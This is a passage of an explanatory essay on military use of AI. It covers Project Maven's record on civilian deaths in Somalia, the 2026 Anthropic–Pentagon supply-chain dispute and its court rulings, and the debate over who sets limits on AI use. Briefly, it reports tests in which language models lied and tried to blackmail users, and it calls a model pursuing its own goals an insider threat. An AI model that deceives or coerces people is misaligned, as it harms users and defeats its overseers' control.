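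This is a good reply to the complaint about American troops, because a person who never claimed a special duty to one country hasn't betrayed one. It is a weaker one to the complaint about China, because someone who objects to surveillance and violence anywhere has the same reason to object to Chinese censorship.

The evidence about loyalty is also thin. Joyner and Bernius acknowledged there was no direct polling of Silicon Valley. They started from a 2018 Gallup poll in which 23 percent of liberals and 39 percent of college graduates were "extremely proud" to be American, and guessed that only a "minuscule percentage" of technology workers felt a strong affinity for the country. A person can be less than extremely proud of a country and still want to help defend it. In the CSET survey a year later, more AI workers felt positive than negative about Pentagon projects.

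They recommended a humanitarian appeal. The Pentagon should tell engineers that the Chinese government would use their tools to watch and oppress its own people, instead of presenting China as an enemy army. This would probably persuade more of the protesters than Hoffman's essay did. But it gives them a reason to refuse to help China, and they would still need a separate reason to help the Pentagon.

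### Whether AI has made strikes more precise

The best such reason would be that AI spares civilians. Hoffman wrote that it could make American weapons more accurate. Matt Zeiler, Clarifai's chief executive, told his staff much the same and said it would help minimize civilian casualties. If Hoffman and Zeiler are right, refusing the work also harms civilians, and by the engineers' own claim about shared responsibility, those who refuse would be partly responsible for that harm.

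In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from military strikes, published the most direct test so far. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before December 2017, when Project Maven's software arrived there, with strikes in the two years after. The arrival date comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

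| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Much of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. Before the software arrived, 64 strikes killed 25 people, or about 0.39 per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, but they killed at least 79. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

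Even the higher rate is not strong evidence against the software. One in seven of the 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of the 153 is about 31. With numbers that small, the difference could easily be chance.

The rules for strikes had also changed. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, the military had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that standard and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Either change could have raised the number of civilian deaths without any AI. The campaign was also already growing. Amnesty International counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian, so the larger jump came before Project Maven could have had much effect.

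The comparison also doesn't separate strikes that used AI from strikes that didn't. In *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the article, Shabibi writes that the number of software-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria is still classified. The Intercept acknowledged that other factors contributed in Somalia, and that measuring AI's role across enough cases was close to impossible. So it concluded only that there was no evidence that Project Maven reduced harm. That is fair, but the data can't rule out that the software prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused.

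Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the article gives no figures from the company to support this. It includes no response from the Pentagon.

One case in the article shows how better detection could kill more people. During the 2019 raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man called Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends were in the vehicle, driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle but couldn't show whether the people inside were farm workers,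 and without it they might not have been attacked.

Detection was often poor. According to Manson's book, the first models were less than 30 percent accurate in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes less than 10 percent, far worse than in the first field trial. The developers had trained the models on drone footage from Somalia, so these figures don't refer to that country. But Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

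The military's own records are unlikely to settle the matter. Airwars estimated in its archived page *US Forces in Somalia* that American forces had killed 91 to 167 civilians in Somalia, while the military acknowledged five deaths. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that US Africa Command stopped sharing its assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

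The military sometimes can't say whether it used AI in a strike. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It was part of a wave of strikes on 85 targets. A senior technology official at US Central Command said that month that Project Maven had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the strike in 2026, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" of AI in the targeting, then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85.

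Comparing strikes that used the software with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules, would help. The war in Iran offers almost no chance to do this, because Maven supported nearly all of the 13,500 American strikes there, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). The system now also includes language models, which can make mistakes that the early image software couldn't. The AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! about a model that misread the Arabic for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a targeting list until someone caught the error. Khlaaf said it was unclear whether AI had played a part in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which caused about 160 civilian casualties. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon has cut key civilian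 protection staff and scrapped a database of records.

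## Who sets the limits when AI companies work for the military

The protesters of 2018 wanted Google to stop helping the Pentagon, but the biggest dispute of 2026 centered on an AI company, Anthropic, that was already helping and wanted to continue. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models were the first of their kind on the military's classified networks. Anthropic objected to only two uses of them, so the argument was now about who decides what the military may do with a company's AI.

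### The Anthropic dispute

In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon gave its officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services, according to AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*. In its negotiations with Anthropic, the Pentagon used the phrase "all lawful purposes". Either wording lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law permits, even if the company objects.

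Anthropic's existing terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to drop either restriction. TechInformed reported that Anthropic said it supported other lawful uses of AI for national security. Relations had also soured over a military raid. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official said that a question about Claude's part in the raid had implied that Anthropic might disapprove because people were shot. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon. According to Constantin's *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (2026), emails that a court later released show that the two sides were fighting over guardrails, not access.

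Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that if it did not accept the terms, the Pentagon could cancel its contract, declare it a supply chain risk or compel it to cooperate. The last two threats are hard to reconcile, since declaring the company a risk implies that Claude is dangerous, while compelling it to cooperate implies that the military can't do without Claude.

On 27 February Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. The label bars a supplier from defense work, and the government had typically reserved it for companies from hostile countries. In a post quoted by Public Notice, a newsletter critical of the administration, he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and President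 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. But the military gave itself up to six months to phase out Claude, which it was then using in the war with Iran. The Pentagon sent Anthropic formal notice on 4 March, according to *Pentagon Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026).

### How both court rulings can stand

Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One designation rested on a defense procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* discusses. Anthropic challenged it before Judge Rita Lin in a federal district court in California. The other rested on a 2018 supply chain security law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Anthropic challenged that one in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to Parloff, who covered the California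 hearing for Lawfare.

Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had submitted its full justification by then, but her opinion, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), states, "The record is slim." She accepted that the military should have wide latitude in choosing its suppliers. But according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), she found that the military had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment and had denied the company the process that the Fifth Amendment required beforehand.

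The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the label two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation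 already under way.

Both rulings stand because each court reviewed a different designation under a different law, and neither can overrule the other. In practice, Anthropic is barred from military work because one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile, because the judges disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favors more regulation of AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. The procedures for the two designations may have differed, but both designations arose from the same dispute in the same week.

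At a hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those concerns would apply to any company's model, including the ones the Pentagon has bought to replace Claude. Claude's built-in refusals are a better reason for concern, because a commander may discover one in the middle of an operation. But a supplier that announces its limits in a contract is very different from one that hides a flaw in its product. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the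 September ruling when Congress's own words pointed to other kinds of threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Krumins and Ligon (2026) reported in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the case was still open in mid-November. A few days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are suggestive, but estimating the odds also requires knowing how many similar requests the court turned down.

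### Google's reversal

Google set its own limits until February 2025, when it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. In April 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

Google's agreement does mention both of Anthropic's concerns, saying the technology "is not intended for" mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons that people don't adequately control. Experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, added that Google has to remove any safeguard in the model that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. Anthropic lost its place partly because of such safeguards.

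OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's red lines before it signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. After customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI obtained some limits, though they left room for interpretation, according to *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI*. Bullock thought they included a real guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, which Google's agreement lacks. But OpenAI has published less of its contract, and other clauses might undermine that guarantee.

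Close to 600 Google employees signed a letter against the classified deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about 1,000. More than 4,000 had signed a protest letter in 2018. Google's workforce has not shrunk by anything close to three-quarters since then, so a much smaller share of employees signed this time.

That doesn't mean fewer employees objected. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, told Nolan that many colleagues had never heard of the deal, because management had not clearly told them about it. Employees also had fewer ways to tell each other, because Google had closed its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. Some who did know were angry. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called the result "shameful".

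Layoffs had already weakened the employees' position, and some executives hope that AI can replace engineers altogether. But the biggest change may be how much Google stood to lose by refusing. In 2018 the company gave up a small contract and perhaps some later ones. In 2026 the government had just blacklisted a competitor for refusing the same clause, while OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. If executives weigh a protest against what the company would lose by giving in, as Olney argued, that potential loss was much larger in 2026.

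Resignations continued anyway. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London who had worked on routing power through electrical grids, used sick leave and vacation to stop working the day after Google announced the deal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she quit in October over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel, and that her letter urged colleagues to "stay human".

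### War on the Rocks in 2026

In August, War on the Rocks published *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an essay that criticizes both sides of the Anthropic dispute but is mostly about testing. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argued that the Pentagon can't check whether the AI it buys works. Kane had advised Congress and the Pentagon on Afghanistan, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

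US Central Command reportedly used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. Nobody can say how many of the system's identifications were correct. In the latest public test, in 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven had scored 80 percent in its first field trial in 2017, although the conditions may have been very different. The 2024 test measured only object recognition, so it can't show how well Claude ranks targets.

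Kane and Chaudhry blamed the gap on rapid adoption and staff cuts. The Pentagon now must adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. But in May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of its independent testing office roughly in half, and the office responsible for AI safeguards lost people to buyouts. The Pentagon therefore relies on test results from the companies that sell the models.

Their historical example is the Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, killing three aircrew. The Patriot was a mature system with one narrow job, and its operators still trusted it when they shouldn't have. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used the same example (CNAS, 2026) and added a newer worry, that language models have lied and tried to blackmail users in tests. For a military, a model that pursues its own goals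 is a kind of insider threat, and neither a contract nor an order from the president would stop it.

Kane and Chaudhry thought it "problematic in several ways" to let private companies set limits on how the military uses their AI, but they also thought the Pentagon's weak testing undermined its claim to be the only judge. A memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June alarmed them most. It requires the government to end contracts with companies that limit what the Pentagon can do with their technology. This gives the Pentagon a reason to prefer the least restrictive vendors at a time when it can't verify what any of them deliver.

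They recommended that Congress pay for independent testing at universities and federally funded research centers, with part of the work done outside the Pentagon. Testing would help with weapons, where much of the danger comes from mistakes, but it would do little about surveillance. A model that tracked every American without error would pass an accuracy test, and critics would object to it even more because it was accurate.

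In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, worried about a different loss of control. His subject is distillation, in which developers train a cheaper "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". They only need to ask the teacher many questions, not see inside it. The Pentagon runs its models on isolated networks, but companies sell much the same models to the public, and Chinese developers can copy those. Elbaum cited a leaderboard on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. He thought it highly likely that distillation explained a significant part of this, but granted that the share was hard to measure.

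Elbaum wanted the Pentagon to place liaison officers inside the leading AI companies. When the officers saw an important advance coming, the government would negotiate a period of exclusive military use before the public release and pay the company an "overmatch premium" for lost sales. Rivals could copy the model after its release, but by then its developer would be close to releasing the next one.

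He mentioned Anthropic's "complex relationship" with the Pentagon only in passing, but the dispute is a serious problem for his plan. Companies would have to show unreleased models to government officials and trust those officials in a negotiation. After what happened to Anthropic, a company might reasonably wonder whether it could say no.

The magazine returned to the subject in November with a podcast, *The Pentagon-Silicon Complex and the Rise of the Neo-Primes* (Weinberger and Panter, 2026). Sharon Weinberger, who wrote *Valley of Death*, discussed what happens when the military depends on technology it doesn't own, including its disputes with Anthropic and SpaceX. Like Olney, she thought the industry had split from the military more over money than ideology.

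Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, and Mullins point out that taxpayers funded the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. They want the government to rebuild its own capacity, starting with the data systems that military AI relies on, and to accept the extra cost. It could still buy commercial technology. Under their plan, the Pentagon would understand its tools better and a supplier would find it harder to cut it off. But as the government owned more of the technology, fewer companies could refuse a use of it, so the limits would have to come from somewhere else.

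### Three answers

The administration says the elected government should decide. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. *In Claude We Trust?* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, agreed that no company should dictate the terms of war. After Lin's ruling, Thayer added in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the military can't plan around an essential tool if its vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

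This is a good argument for buying from someone else. It also justifies keeping Claude out of weapons that contractors build, since the restrictions would come with the model. It doesn't justify forbidding those contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. Thayer himself wrote that a company may decline the government's business.

The administration's answer also depends heavily on the word "lawful". Legal experts told Nolan that federal agencies can legally buy Americans' personal data from brokers and analyze it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance. The Pentagon also interprets its own weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, and can rewrite it. So under an "all lawful purposes" contract, the Pentagon would set some of the most important limits on itself.

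The second answer is that suppliers may set terms. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* describes the dispute as an ordinary procurement disagreement, in which a company can refuse to supply its product for uses it considers unsafe and the government can buy from another vendor. On this view, Anthropic's refusal was not a veto, because the government could buy elsewhere.

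The strength of that argument depends on how many vendors there are. When the dispute began, the Pentagon had authorized only one company's frontier models for its most secret networks, and a refusal by the only supplier is close to a veto. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number to eight, which makes Michael's complaint about "one private company" much weaker. But a supplier's terms also protect the public less now, because the Pentagon can choose whichever vendor sets the fewest limits. A company can also abandon its own limits, as Google did.

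Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders gave the third answer, that the public should rely on neither the Pentagon nor the companies. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), they accepted that the Pentagon would seek every lawful advantage and that companies would try to win customers' confidence. They argued that people who find mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable should get new laws passed against them, along with stronger legal protections for companies in government procurement. Such laws would bind the Pentagon whichever AI model it used. Thayer also thought Congress should help set the terms of war.

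Even if Congress passes a law, the Pentagon may not carry it out. Kane and Chaudhry found that Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight committee for military AI, but the Pentagon had set up none of them by their deadlines. Secrecy would also make violations hard to detect. The red line on surveillance looks easier to write into law than the one on weapons, since Congress could require a warrant before agencies buy or search Americans' data in bulk. For weapons, Congress would have to decide how much human judgment is enough.
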